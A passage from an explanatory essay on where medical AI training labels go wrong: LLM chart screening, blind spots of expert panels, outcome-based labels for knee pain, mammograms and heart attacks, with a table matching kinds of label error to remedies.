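| Agreement with individual physicians (1 = perfect) | 0.31 | 0.75 |

GPT-5 mini agreed with the physicians mostly because it seldom reported an error, and most charts contained none. A program that always answered "no error" would have matched the final verdict on 86.5% of the charts, while two physicians agreed with each other on only 81.9%. A hospital that chose its screening model by agreement with doctors would have picked the one that found the fewest errors. The scores also depend on each model's cut-off for reporting an error. On returning patients, the six models' AUCs were all between 0.65 and 0.73, so GPT-5 mini would have flagged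 more cases with a different cut-off.

*Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis*, a 2025 preprint that appears to cover many of the same visits, also tested a trigger that combines fixed rules with a language model. The trigger flagged 110 of 207 return visits. A physician who reviewed a sample of 40 visits without seeing the model's output estimated that 45% of the flagged visits contained a missed opportunity, and found none in the visits the model had cleared.

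People can also do the first screening. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, clinicians skimmed 2,937 charts flagged by electronic triggers at five children's emergency departments and set aside 95% as unlikely to contain an error. They reviewed the remaining 151 in detail and found missed diagnostic opportunities in 76. They didn't review the other 2,786 in detail, so the study can't show how many errors the screening missed.

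Triggers select only patients who came back or got worse in hospital. A hospital that wants to know its error rates also needs a random sample of all its patients, with extra cases from groups that doctors may find hard to diagnose. A random sample of 200 stroke patients from the invented hospital would include only about 20 with atypical symptoms. If the experts instead reviewed 100 atypical patients and could establish each patient's true condition, they could estimate the miss rate for that group to within about 10 percentage points. Loss correction could then use a separate error rate for these patients.

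To correct a training label, the reviewers must record the right diagnosis as well as a verdict of "missed opportunity". The verdict alone doesn't identify the right diagnosis, and some missed opportunities are delays that ended with a correct one.

### What no panel can see

A patient's chart may not contain the evidence that would reveal a misdiagnosis. Rastall, in *AI on AI*, an essay on diagnostic AI, describes a stroke patient whom doctors diagnose with an inner-ear disease and send home without an MRI. Unless the patient returns to the same hospital and a doctor there connects the two visits, the chart looks just like that of someone who had an inner-ear disease. Ten neurologists could read it and all agree with the wrong diagnosis. A model that learns only from such records can't learn to correct mistakes like this one. It can still become more accurate than its records where their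 errors are random, so Rastall goes too far in concluding that AI trained on them can never be more accurate than the current healthcare system.

The same problem affects the retinal photographs. Diabetes can cause swelling at the centre of the retina, which doctors normally diagnose with a depth scan or a stereoscopic photograph. The specialists had only flat photographs, so they looked for fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. They could not measure the thickness of the retina from a flat photograph, however long they discussed it.

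A better test can settle diagnoses that an expert panel can't. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists used CT scans to decide which of seven abnormalities each patient had. They then judged whether each abnormality was also visible on the patient's ordinary X-ray, so that a model wouldn't be marked wrong for missing something an X-ray can't show. But this second step makes the reference answers depend on what radiologists can see, and they may call a finding invisible when a model could detect it. The method also covers only patients whom a doctor sent for a CT scan.

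Experts can also share a belief about what matters in an image. If medical training teaches them all to ignore a certain sign, they will ignore it before and after discussion.

### Labels from what happened to the patient

In lecture slides titled *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan criticise training medical AI on human judgements, citing the retinal model of Gulshan and colleagues as an example. A model trained this way automates doctors' judgement, including its errors and biases. They argue that AI should learn "from nature, not humans", and suggest asking what a drug trial with an unlimited budget would measure.

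Radiologists grade knee arthritis on X-rays by a standard scale, but Black patients and other underserved groups report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays alone, instead of predicting the radiologists' grade. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the training data covered 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and the test data covered another 1,295. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

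The researchers then measured how much of the difference in pain between groups disappeared after adjusting for what the X-ray showed. According to Allegretto's (2023) report in *SIIM* on a talk by Obermeyer, the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's predictions for 43%. For example, if Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, a gap of 9.1 points would remain after adjusting for the grades and 5.7 after adjusting for the predictions.

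The result suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard scale leaves out. A panel of radiologists using that scale would have left them out too, however carefully they discussed each knee. But reported pain can depend on medication, mood or work as well as on the joint, so predicting it is a different task from diagnosing arthritis. The 43% would also be misleading if the network had partly learned to recognise a patient's race from the image and to predict more pain for Black patients.

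For mammograms, a developer can use as the label either the radiologist's verdict or whether the woman received a cancer diagnosis in the following years. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women and find 60 cancers, which biopsies confirm. Within two years, 20 of the women they cleared receive a cancer diagnosis. Those 20 mammograms would be labelled healthy under the radiologists' verdicts but cancer under follow-up. If 12 of the 20 tumours left some trace on the original image, a model trained on the follow-up labels could learn to find cancers that the radiologists missed.

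The other eight tumours were too small to show or had not yet begun to grow, so their labels train the model to find something that is not in the image. A longer follow-up would catch more slow-growing tumours but add more labels of this kind. Women who move away also look healthy in the data unless the developer excludes them or traces them through a cancer registry. These numbers are invented, but any label based on follow-up involves the same choices.

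Obermeyer and Mullainathan's main example is the heart attack study. They trained their model to predict blockages found by catheterisation, which they call "a good (but not perfect) proxy for ground truth", rather than a doctor's diagnosis, an abnormal electrocardiogram or a raised troponin level. Because this label can differ from the judgement of the doctor who ordered the test, using it revealed over-testing.

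However, very few patients have such a label. Only about 7,100 of the study's 246,265 visits led to a stress test or catheterisation, so for the other patients Mullainathan and Obermeyer had to rely on weaker evidence, such as deaths in the following month.

Even a biopsy result depends on judgement. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which observers examining the tissue agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.5).

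Some patients never get a verified outcome:

- patients whom doctors send home untested and who recover, go to another hospital or die without an autopsy;
- patients who get better on a treatment that would have worked for several diseases, such as antibiotics for a suspected pneumonia;
- patients who are too frail for the definitive test, or who can't afford it or refuse it.

These patients differ from those with a verified outcome, so a model trained only on verified cases may be wrong about them. Rastall recommends following patients for years across different health systems. This would find strokes that another hospital diagnosed later, but gathering the data is slow. Allegretto reports that Obermeyer's team needed several years to acquire the data for one study of electrocardiograms.

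The most direct solution is to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would have sent home. Suppose a hospital gave an MRI scan to 400 such patients with dizziness and found strokes in 12 of them. It could then estimate that between 1.3% and 4.7% of all such patients have a stroke, and it would have 400 verified labels from a group that normally has none. MRI is safe enough to use this way for most people. Catheterisation is too risky, so for suspected heart attacks a hospital would have to rely on blood tests and follow-up.

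The right remedy therefore depends on why the label is wrong:

| Kind of error | Example | Remedy that reaches it | Remedy that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A tired doctor writes "gastroenteritis" for a clear appendicitis | More records, a majority vote, or correction with known error rates | None of these fails, though rare diseases may have too few records |
| Systematic, but some experts recognise it | Most readers overlook a microaneurysm | Discussion by a panel, on a sample that includes the affected patients | More records or a majority vote |
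| Systematic, and all experts share it | The standard scale leaves out a source of knee pain | A verified outcome that does not depend on the experts' opinion | A panel of any size |
| Untested | Doctors send a stroke patient home without a scan | Tests for a random sample of untested patients, or follow-up if the disease soon shows itself | A panel that reviews the existing chart |
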